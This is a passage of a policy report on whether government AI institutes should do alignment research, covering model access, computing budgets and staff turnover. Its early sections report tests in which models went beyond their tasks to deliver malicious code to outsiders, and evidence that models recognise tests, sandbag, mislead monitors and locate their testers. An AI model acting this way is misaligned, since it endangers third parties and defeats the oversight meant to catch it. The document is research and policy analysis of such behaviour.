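The incident also led to a new test. The institute wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has a hacking challenge to solve and could attack someone outside the challenge. It ran them on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026), and Järviniemi and colleagues compared eight models. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The other six did so in 8 per cent or fewer. The failure in one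 test led to an investigation of its causes and to a better test. An institute that could not investigate causes would have learned less from its mistake.

### Models that recognise tests

Two of the eight models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, never reached the final stage of an attack, so both scored zero. The researchers had to look at the models' motives to see how they differed. When GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason in its written reasoning was practical, such as an obstacle it could not get past. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5's zero would therefore be much less reassuring than Opus 5.5's if future versions of both models were better at overcoming obstacles.

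A model's motives matter even more when it suspects it is being tested. It may look safer than it is if it suspects an alignment test, or more dangerous than it is if it attacks because it believes its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt.

Both kinds of suspicion appeared in the 100 scenarios. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the other models. It was right because the test was a simulation, but its attacks still went beyond what it had been asked to do. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test.

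The institute's researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about which of these explained the improvement. Running the same test more times would not settle the question, because the models would score well in either case.

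Testers can try to separate how a model behaves when it suspects a test from how it behaves when it doesn't by comparing runs. Suppose a model attacks in six of 300 runs, or 2 per cent. In 240 of the runs it writes that someone may be testing its alignment, and it never attacks in those. All six attacks come from the other 60 runs, a rate of 10 per cent. But if the model suspected a test in half of those 60 without saying so, and behaved well in that half, its attack rate when it suspects nothing is 20 per cent.

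A model may be able to work out much more than it writes. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. The question may have prompted the thought, so this does not prove that the model had been hiding anything. Finding out whether it had would require looking inside the model, which is alignment research.

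Evaluators can also make their tests more realistic. For the November 2025 tests, Souly and colleagues imitated the tools and habits of a real coding assistant. They then asked models to distinguish the simulation from records of the institute's staff using the assistant for everyday work. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the sabotage scenarios, an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17 per cent of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 36 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

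This solved only part of the problem. Models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios when asked, however realistic the setting, because few real users give an AI system the task of making another less autonomous. In April 2026 AISI reported that all four models in its larger study could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use.

Agents can also find clues on their own. In another experiment that month, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test system and tried to keep it from learning where it was running. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

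Testers also cannot discard every run in which a model claims to be in a simulation, because models sometimes reason this way in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76 per cent of its staff's real use of a model. At that rate, a million tasks would include 7,600 in which a model might treat real people as simulated. They also point out that motivated reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic analysed an earlier incident, it concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

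### Where a government could draw the line

A ban on training models would be the easiest rule to enforce. Training uses a lot of computing power and leaves records, so an auditor could check whether an institute had done any.

Testing is hard to separate from alignment research because some good tests involve training models. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an auditing game that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. In an auditing game, one team gives some of a set of models a hidden trait, usually by training, and another team tries to work out which models have it. A tester who suspects sandbagging can also train the model briefly on correct answers. If its score jumps from 30 to 85 per cent after 20 examples, it could probably have answered most of the questions correctly before the training.

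Testing safeguards can also require training models. In October 2026 the institute assessed open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. It found that this was effective but that further training could undo the protection. A tester who was not allowed to train models could not check for that weakness directly, so a ban on training would prevent some ordinary evaluation. The ban would still allow an institute to spend years on mathematical proofs about debate, which require no training, even though supporters of an evaluation-only role most want to exclude that work.

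Another possible rule would count work as evaluation if it helps ministers judge a risk, and as alignment research if it helps a developer improve its product. This rule has some appeal because it ties the institute to public decisions, but the same finding usually serves both groups. A report that GPT-6 Astra attacks outsiders in simulations can help ministers prepare and show OpenAI what to fix. The institute also shared its transcripts of the July incident with both Anthropic and the non-profit evaluator METR.

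Classifying work by who wanted the answer, instead of who ends up using it, cannot separate testing from alignment research. A minister could reasonably ask whether any known training method will keep the next generation of models honest, and answering that could take an alignment team a decade. The rule may still help an institute choose its priorities.

The distinction between measuring a model and changing it is more promising, but not if a government applies it literally. The October researchers changed the summaries that Mythos 5 worked from, and sandbagging researchers may change the models themselves, in both cases to learn something. The distinction should depend on the purpose of the change. An institute could be allowed to alter a model or its surroundings to find out how the model behaves and why, but not to develop improvements for others to adopt.

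This version gives sensible results in most cases. It allows the sabotage tests, the sandbagging game, the protein study and the investigation of Mythos 5, but excludes the alignment team's attempt to turn debate into a training method. The line falls between explaining misbehaviour and trying to correct it, which is roughly where people with different views might accept it.

The sycophancy study shows how hard it can be to separate testing from alignment research. *Ask Don't Tell*, which AISI published in April 2026, found that the way people phrase their input affects how sycophantic a model is. If, hypothetically, 50 out of 100 people who told a model their opinion got undeserved agreement, compared with 20 out of 100 who put the same point as a question, those figures would measure sycophancy and also show people how to get a franker answer. The paper's subtitle, *Reducing Sycophancy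 in Large Language Models*, states its practical aim. A rule that let the institute publish the figures but not the advice would save almost no staff time.

Despite mixed cases like this, a government could still use the rule to decide which large programmes its institute may start. The rule clearly separates a hacking test, which is measurement, from a theorem about debate training. It would be less useful for managing a single investigation, where the same experiment can produce both an explanation and a remedy.

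Suppose the institute suspects that training taught Mythos 5 to reach convenient conclusions. To test this, it trains two copies of an open-weight model on difficult tasks. The first copy earns a reward whenever it finishes a task. The second earns the same reward unless it justified its actions with claims the evidence did not support. In simulations, the first copy attacks outsiders in 40 of 100 runs, and the second in five. The researchers now have good evidence about the cause of the behaviour, and the same experiment has given them a training method that reduces it.

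The rule would allow this experiment because the researchers ran it to explain a failure, but it would not allow them to spend the next year refining the reward for developers to use. The rule would be hard to apply to a test of whether the improved copy is really more honest, because both the investigators and anyone developing the method would need that test.

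## Do governments get enough model access and computing power?

An institute's ability to pursue an alignment study often depends on what the developer lets it see. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confirm why Mythos 5 had attacked real people because they lacked details of Anthropic's training. Public documents suggest that the British and American institutes get enough access to test leading models and study their behaviour. There is much less evidence that they can examine how training produced that behaviour.

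### Levels of access

Access can mean anything from using a company's chatbot to retraining its best model. The table lists seven levels, starting with those that companies grant most easily.

| Access | What researchers can do | Research that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests and read the answers, with the company's filters on | Studies of ordinary behaviour, such as sycophancy |
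| Model without safeguards | Do the same with filters and refusals reduced or removed | Tests of dangerous skills |
| Visible reasoning | Read everything the model writes before it answers | Studies of a model's motives and of whether it suspects a test |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on examples they choose | Checks for sandbagging, and for whether good behaviour survives more training |
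| Weights and internal activity | Inspect and alter what happens inside the model | Interpretability, and probes for deception |
| Training checkpoints | Compare copies saved at different points in training | Studies of when and why a bad habit appeared |
| Large-scale training | Train a leading model in a new way | Proof that a new method works at full scale |

A public interface often hides what testers most want to see. If a filter blocks 97 of 100 requests for help with a computer virus, testers learn almost nothing about how the model itself would respond. Companies also tend to show users a summary of a model's reasoning, which may leave out any mention that the model might be in a test.

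Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, help researchers find out what caused a behaviour. Suppose a company saves a checkpoint after every tenth of its model's training. The one from halfway through hides errors in 2 per cent of programming jobs, and the next hides them in 14 per cent. Researchers can then look at what the company changed between the two, perhaps by adding tasks that rewarded reports with no errors in them. With only the finished model, they would have to guess which part of the training was responsible.

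The levels don't always come in this order. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its developer may keep the checkpoints and training data private. A company can also give white-box access without handing over the weights, by letting researchers run their analyses on its own computers. This protects the model from theft, though the company may be able to see what the researchers are looking for.

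Much alignment research can be done without a company's help. Theorists can work on debate or the mathematics of training without a model. With an open-weight model, researchers can build probes, plant backdoors and compare training methods. The main weakness of these experiments is that their results may not carry over to more capable closed models. A probe that detects deception in an open-weight model could fail on a closed one, and checking this would require white-box access to the closed model.

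### What companies have agreed to share

Pre-release access was hard to get at first. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had not let the UK institute test their newest models before release, although companies had backed such testing at the Bletchley summit. The institute had announced in February that it had begun pre-release testing, so some companies had evidently given it access.

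By that autumn the British and American institutes were jointly testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, during what NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls "a limited period of pre-deployment access". The American institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

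Access became deeper in 2025. CyberScoop reported that, between May and August, OpenAI gave the UK institute models without guardrails, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and the models it uses to monitor safety. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave the US and UK institutes access "at various stages of model development", which could mean training checkpoints or just a few nearly finished versions. Most of this work was about stopping misuse, for which testers need to see the safeguards more than the training.

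Britain's published agreements with the companies are much vaguer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses the institute, signed the first, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, in February 2025. Under it, Anthropic and the institute would continue their joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, but it contains no terms for access to models.

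An agreement with OpenAI followed in July. OpenAI was already sharing its leading models for safety evaluations, and the agreement added a programme for exchanging technical information, according to TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China*. DSIT's announcement, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, describes the agreement as voluntary and not legally binding. The Anthropic memorandum is also voluntary and not legally binding.

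Google DeepMind promised more that December. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to do joint AI safety research. The memorandum lasts 36 months but is also voluntary. It does not define "priority" or "technical access", so the company could arguably comply by giving the institute the ordinary interface a few days early. It also does not mention weights, checkpoints, fine-tuning or computing power for the institute's research.

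Google DeepMind's Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that the company would share "our proprietary models, data and ideas". The institute's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, mentions shared data and ideas but not models. The omission may just be loose drafting, since the memorandum does cover models.

Of the four British agreements, this one most clearly includes alignment research. The partners planned to study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, which the institute described as monitoring "for alignment". Isaac and Larter also listed "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions correctly but behaves in ways that are bad for people's wellbeing.

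The fourth agreement, with Microsoft in May 2026, covers methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, tests of safeguards, and research on how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. Neither Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* nor AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* specifies a level of access or mentions alignment research.

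The US center announced its own agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on the same day. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements support testing in classified environments and allow "other research", which the announcement does not describe.

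Institutes may have better access than these documents show. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers who share non-public information with outside assessors usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. OpenAI's help in 2025 came before or around the time of its memorandum and went well beyond it. But an institute planning a two-year alignment project needs to know what it will have next year, and the published memoranda don't specify that.

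### How quickly access can end

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without letting the UK institute test it first. This was the first time the company had excluded the institute from its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some people in Britain feared only the US government would review the most advanced models.

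The reason is still unclear. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but the same had been true of Mythos 5, which the institute did test, as Ticong (2026) noted in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Ticong also reported that Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after the July incident in the institute's tests. Anthropic may therefore have had its own security reasons, or the US government may already have asked it to wait.

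The American request became public later that month, after Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reported that he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but that he added that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

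Losing model access for a few weeks harms testing more than it harms most alignment research, because testing is most useful before release. Researchers studying why models deceive people can use the previous model in the meantime.

Alignment researchers have more to lose than evaluators if a company withdraws or alters the model they are studying. A team that has run 600 of 1,000 planned experiments can't run the rest on a new version, because any difference in the results might come from the update. Keeping the same version for many months therefore matters more to alignment researchers than getting early access. A memorandum could require the company to keep each tested version available for, say, a year, with its reasoning visible, but none of the published British memoranda does.

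### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have recently gained access that seems deeper than anything companies have publicly promised a government institute. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, the non-profit METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

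In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* that it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. People with this access can learn of things a company has not thought to tell them, such as an internal discussion of a failed training run that an outside tester would not know to ask about.

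OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which normally requires white-box access, so depending on its scope, its role could bring an outsider much closer to alignment research on OpenAI's models.

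Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale for judging such arrangements. At the first level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover one system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they can rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the first level and judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Employee-like access probably meets some of the second level's requirements.

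Leaving deep access to the non-profits and reading their reports would cost a government little, and METR can compare several companies. However, the companies chose these evaluators, agreed the scope of their work, and can end the arrangements, just as they can stop sharing models with an institute. A government would also still need some access of its own to reproduce a worrying result.

### Can the law guarantee access?

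The European Union has the strongest existing powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the act lets it request access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. This gives the EU's AI Office a legal basis for requesting more access than the public interface provides. The UK institute has no such legal basis.

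These powers are of limited use for research because the Commission can evaluate a model only to check whether its provider is obeying the law or to investigate risks on the scale of the whole EU. An investigation of a model that had attacked real people could easily qualify. A two-year study of how reward schemes affect honesty in general would be harder to justify, even if it needed the same checkpoints.

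The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer reported in December 2026 that the draft had one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If it became law, American officials could have a position like METR's at Anthropic without needing the company's consent. British officials would gain nothing directly, though AISI announced in April 2024 that the two countries had agreed to share access to models.

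Legal powers also work better for some levels of access than for others. A regulator can order a company to hand over a model without safeguards, and can check that it did. But some access depends on the cooperation of the company's engineers, as when OpenAI built special tools for the UK institute in 2025. A company under compulsion might supply only what the order lists and answer every further question through its lawyers. An unhelpful company could badly slow alignment research while obeying the law, because nobody knows in advance which details of the training will matter.

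### Computing power and money

Testing can use a lot of computing power. Testers need about 100 runs to measure a success rate near 50 per cent to within ten percentage points, and about 2,400 to measure it to within two. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. This saving helps an institute with a fixed budget, but training experiments can cost far more than any test.

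Government institutes probably still can't train models at the scale of a leading company, but the gap is smaller than many people assumed. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most Claude models released that year with under 10^26 arithmetic operations. He also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

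Britain has public computers that could do a meaningful fraction of this. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. If each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, the machine would need about a year and a half for 10^26 operations. The institute could not have it to itself for nearly that long, because other scientists use it too. A run of 10^24 operations would take about five days, which is enough for serious experiments on smaller models.

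At the same speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. If chips rented for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million, well above the UK institute's £66 million annual budget. A run a hundredth of the size would cost about $1.4 million, which the institute could afford several times a year. Researchers comparing two training methods need at least two runs, and usually more to rule out chance.

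The non-profit Resolution faces the same limits. Its first fundraising goal of $100–150 million would pay for roughly one run of 10^26 operations at that price, with little or nothing left for staff. If its early work succeeds, it would try to raise at least ten times as much. The UK institute and Resolution therefore have resources of a similar order, far below those of the companies. Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts, while Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment.

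Kaplan's figure also leaves out much of what a company spends. Before a final training run, its researchers try many ideas that fail and learn methods they don't publish. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms, though he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An institute that could use 10^26 operations but only published methods would probably train a weaker model than Anthropic could for the same money. The institute might learn little from its results about the models that matter.

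Joint experiments could avoid most of this cost. The institute could design a reward meant to discourage hidden errors, and a company could use its own computers to train one version of a model with that reward and one without it. The institute would then test both. It would have to trust the company to train them as agreed, so it would want the training logs and some checkpoints. Google DeepMind's memorandum covers joint research, which could include such a project, but does not guarantee one.

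### Which research needs the best models?

Irving thinks only a small part of alignment research is easiest to do inside an AI company. *Reflections on AISI* gives full-scale reinforcement learning and research that needs full white-box access to the most capable models as examples. If Irving is right, institutes can do valuable alignment research with the access they have, and can do more with open-weight models and modest computing power.

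The UK institute's record mostly supports him. Its work on debate needed little or no access to leading models, and its studies of sabotage and of the July attack used the models' answers and written reasoning. But to test their suspicion about Anthropic's training, the researchers in the July study would have needed the reward records, the checkpoints, or a new training run. Institutes that want to explain the failures of leading models will keep running into this limit, though it may never affect those that want to develop theory.

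The founders of Resolution, who include Irving, give a different reason to worry about access. They expect companies to keep some of their best models from the public for long periods, and they think outsiders may need strong security before a company will share them. A company might also be unable to share a model if it is "not the sole decision maker". They wrote this before the September hold, which showed how that could happen. Constantin (2026) had already reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

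The two views are compatible because researchers can study a leading model, as they did with Mythos 5, or use it to do research. Resolution wants leading models to help prove theorems and run experiments. A theorist who doesn't need to study a company's model may still want the best one as an assistant, and will work more slowly without it. As AI systems do more of the research, losing access to them will hinder theory groups more, including any at an institute.

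Better security would remove one reason for companies to refuse access to their models. In October 2026 AISI described the security changes it had made since the July attack and those it still planned. A large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. This is a reason to put alignment research that needs unreleased models at an institute that already has to secure them for testing.

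Security would not have prevented the White House's request, because it was about which governments saw the models first. The US center does not face this problem at home, but every other institute does as long as most leading developers are American. The best fallback is the leading open-weight models, which are only months behind closed ones in the UK institute's hacking tests. Researchers who lost access to American models could use them to keep studying deception, probes and training methods, and would mainly lose the ability to check their findings on the newest systems.

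## Can alignment research survive changes of government and staff?

A new minister or a group of resignations can end an alignment project, while losing access to a model may delay it by a few weeks. Changes of government or staff threaten alignment research more than testing because tests take days or weeks, whereas projects under the UK institute's Alignment Project can last two years. Britain changed prime minister in July 2024 and again in July 2026.

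Interruptions harm alignment research more than evaluation. Testers who stop halfway can keep their questions and code and finish later, at worst on a newer model. A theory team's knowledge is harder to preserve because much of it is about which proofs failed and why, which researchers rarely publish.

Suppose an institute has eight alignment researchers, and each has a one-in-four chance of leaving in any year. After three years, only three or four of them would probably remain. If two people understood a line of work at the start, there is a one-in-three chance that both will have left by then. The risk is probably higher in practice, because close colleagues often leave together, as several of the UK team did when they moved to the non-profit Resolution.

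### The American center

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to help carry out an executive order on AI that the president had signed days earlier. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute stayed open inside NIST, the measurement agency, but nearly lost its staff.

The danger came from the White House memo about firing probationary employees. Dean Ball explained in Hyperdimensional that these include new recruits, people who have moved between agencies, and sometimes even people promoted into management. They are much easier to fire than other civil servants. An institute barely a year old consists almost entirely of such people, so any institute is especially vulnerable in its first years. The administration later added a paragraph to the memo saying it was not ordering agencies to fire anyone.

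The center then changed its name twice. In 2026, it lost two directors. The government fired one within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

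In November the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Some critics feared the administration might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more funding.

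The center had no alignment programme, so alignment research cannot have caused these troubles. Its focus on evaluation did not protect its leadership, its publications or its distance from politicians. That focus may still have helped the center survive, since Ball's 2025 defence of the center relied on its testing work and its lack of regulatory powers. The center was still testing models and signing agreements with companies in 2026.

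The same administration started AI Forge, the defence research programme that covers much of what others call alignment. American officials have therefore not clearly favoured evaluation over alignment research since 2025. They have been more willing to support either when they could connect it to defence or to competition with China.

### The British institute

The UK institute has been reorganised more than the American center, with less apparent harm. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded it. Keir Starmer's Labour government took it over in July 2024 and renamed it in February 2025. Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026 without a general election.

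The change of name could have ended the institute's interest in misaligned AI, but a letter from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology about the new name left room for alignment research under a security label. The department wrote that Britain should "not only focus on the security risks of today, but on tomorrow too", and cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, on risks that could arise if people no longer directed AI systems.

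The institute's leaders and ministers have changed often. In autumn 2025 its founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior post in its parent department. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Around the same time, Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as science secretary and Kanishka Narayan became the minister responsible for the institute. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had just taken on a second job as the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

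A larger change followed in July 2026, when Burnham broke up the institute's parent department only three years after Sunak created it. Responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, according to that office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* reports that Kendall and the science minister, Patrick Vallance, left the government, but Narayan kept his job.

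Dunlop wrote in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, published by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that reorganisations like this can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new computer systems, bringing civil servants' salaries into line, and lost productivity. Dunlop called the break-up short-termism because the department had only just recovered from the difficulties of being set up. James Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that a consultant had given up on getting any work done before September or October, while the reorganisation continued.

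The institute may have lost some time too. In July 2026 a committee of MPs asked to meet it, and almost two months passed before anyone confirmed the request, according to a letter from the Business and Trade Committee (2026). The letter doesn't give a reason for the delay, which may have been unrelated to the reorganisation. The institute's research evidently continued, because it published its study of Mythos 5 in October.

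One reason is that the people who took charge already knew the institute. Henry de Zoete, who became director in August 2026 when Beaumont returned to GCHQ, had helped to establish it, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The new chief strategy officer had been head of safety in the institute's predecessor taskforce and had later set the institute's research strategy, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Leung gave up both her full-time jobs at the end of September but remained vice-chair.

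The institute also has support from several parties. In the November 2026 exchange that Byrne transcribed, Burnham told MPs that the institute was "a global asset" and that Sunak deserved credit for founding it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which praised the institute's work that month, has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. A future government of any of those parties would have little reason to treat the institute as a rival's project, as many Republicans treated the American one.

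Growth in staff and money is consistent with this. The institute grew from dozens of employees to hundreds in two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026). That count must include many people in policy and operations, since Narayan put the number of technical experts at just over a hundred in October 2026.

That month HM Treasury confirmed an "additional £120 million" for the institute. Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the money was part of a Budget with more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. HM Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover, although the same announcement promises £10 million "per year" for studying how AI will change jobs. The money would nearly double the institute's £66 million annual budget if spread over two years, or increase it by about a third if spread over five.

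But the institute's survival did not protect its alignment programme from disruption. Although the institute had cross-party support and a growing budget, people left its alignment team before Burnham took office, and a second round of alignment grants appears to have been lost in 2026. In Britain, losing a few people has so far interrupted alignment research more than changes of government have.

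### Pay and turnover

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. In 2025 the institute advertised research jobs with total pay of £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority. Anthropic was then advertising research jobs in San Francisco that started at around $300,000 (roughly £230,000), not counting any shares in the company. A senior researcher at the institute could therefore get a large pay rise by taking a fairly junior post at Anthropic.

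But pay doesn't seem to explain the best-known departures of 2026. Irving and his colleagues left to start a non-profit, and Beaumont went back to an intelligence agency. The Cabinet Office attributed Leung's decision to personal circumstances and announced that she would also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on the institute's strategy, became head of the Cooperative AI Foundation, another non-profit. None of them joined an AI company, though less prominent staff may have done so without an announcement.

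Higher salaries might still help the institute replace the people it lost. It needs experienced research directors, and few people have led an alignment team outside a company. Paying eight alignment researchers £100,000 more each would cost £800,000 a year, or about 1.2 per cent of the £66 million budget. Finding that money would be easier than persuading the Treasury to allow the higher salaries and explaining to the institute's testers why their colleagues earn so much more.

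Money alone probably wouldn't have kept the alignment team, since Resolution's founders wanted a large organisation devoted to one subject. A government that wants to keep such people could give them a fixed research budget and protect them from urgent testing work. Both measures depend on managers staying long enough to keep their promises.

### Companies close and redirect teams too

A government that left alignment research to companies would face similar problems. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Less than a year later, in May 2024, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI broke it up. The UK institute has now lasted three years.

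OpenAI also closed its mission alignment team in February 2026. Despite its name, the team mainly helped staff and the public understand the company's mission, so its closure is weaker evidence about the stability of technical research.

Anthropic's interpretability team kept its researchers but changed its goals. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team was moving from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while methods for translating a model's internal activity into text were working better. Such tools were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its products.

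Anthropic's decision was probably reasonable, and an institute might have made the same one. But it means fewer people at a leading company are now pursuing a full explanation of how models work. If nobody else takes up the question, progress will slow. Governments could fund some of this work, but they too would need to resist asking for results within 18 months.

Companies and governments differ in what makes them change course. A company may redirect researchers because a rival has released a better model, and it doesn't have to explain the decision to the public. A government usually has to answer to a legislature, as the American administration found when Congress asked about the missing reports. Non-profits depend on donors. University researchers with permanent posts are the most secure, but most rely on grants to pay for staff and computers.

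Leaving a line of research to a single organisation of any kind is therefore risky. If an institute, a company and a non-profit each had a 40 per cent chance of dropping it within three years, and decided independently, the chance of all three dropping it would be only about 6 per cent. In practice the decisions are not fully independent, because a sudden advance in AI can change priorities everywhere at once.

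### What if AI systems soon do the research?

How much continuity alignment research needs depends partly on how long people will keep doing most of it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

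If they are right, two or three years of stability may be enough. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and Britain doesn't have to hold a general election until August of that year. A team that stayed together until the end of 2028 could work through most of the period in which human researchers still lead the research. Burnham's arrival shows that a British government can change before an election is due, but the institute came through that change fairly well.

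Each departure also does more damage if the short forecasts are right. If it takes six months to replace an alignment researcher and another year for the replacement to become fully useful, the institute loses 18 months of work. That is 15% of a ten-year programme, but three-quarters of the time left in a programme with 24 months to run. An institute that believes the short forecasts should therefore concentrate on keeping its researchers and worry less about reforms that would take years to pass.

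The choice of research would change too. A proof that needs five years of human effort would arrive too late, unless AI systems could finish it much faster. People would still have to choose the problems and check the answers. Researchers who have spent years on debate would do this better than newcomers, so some long-term theory could be worth continuing even if they never finish it themselves.

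The forecasts could easily be wrong. Before this update, even the group's most bullish author gave such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Estimates that have moved this far can move back, and a deliberate slowdown, which several company leaders have called for, would delay its arrival. If AI systems did not replace top researchers until 2035, the institutes would first have to survive at least two national elections in each country. Ministers can't know whether such AI will arrive soon or late, so they need arrangements that help in the next two years and can last longer if necessary.

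Governments would also still need experts after AI systems took over most research. An AI company might then present a safety case that its own models had largely written, based on methods no person had invented. That case would be harder to assess than today's claims, and an institute that had lost its alignment researchers would have few people able to assess it.

### A basis in law

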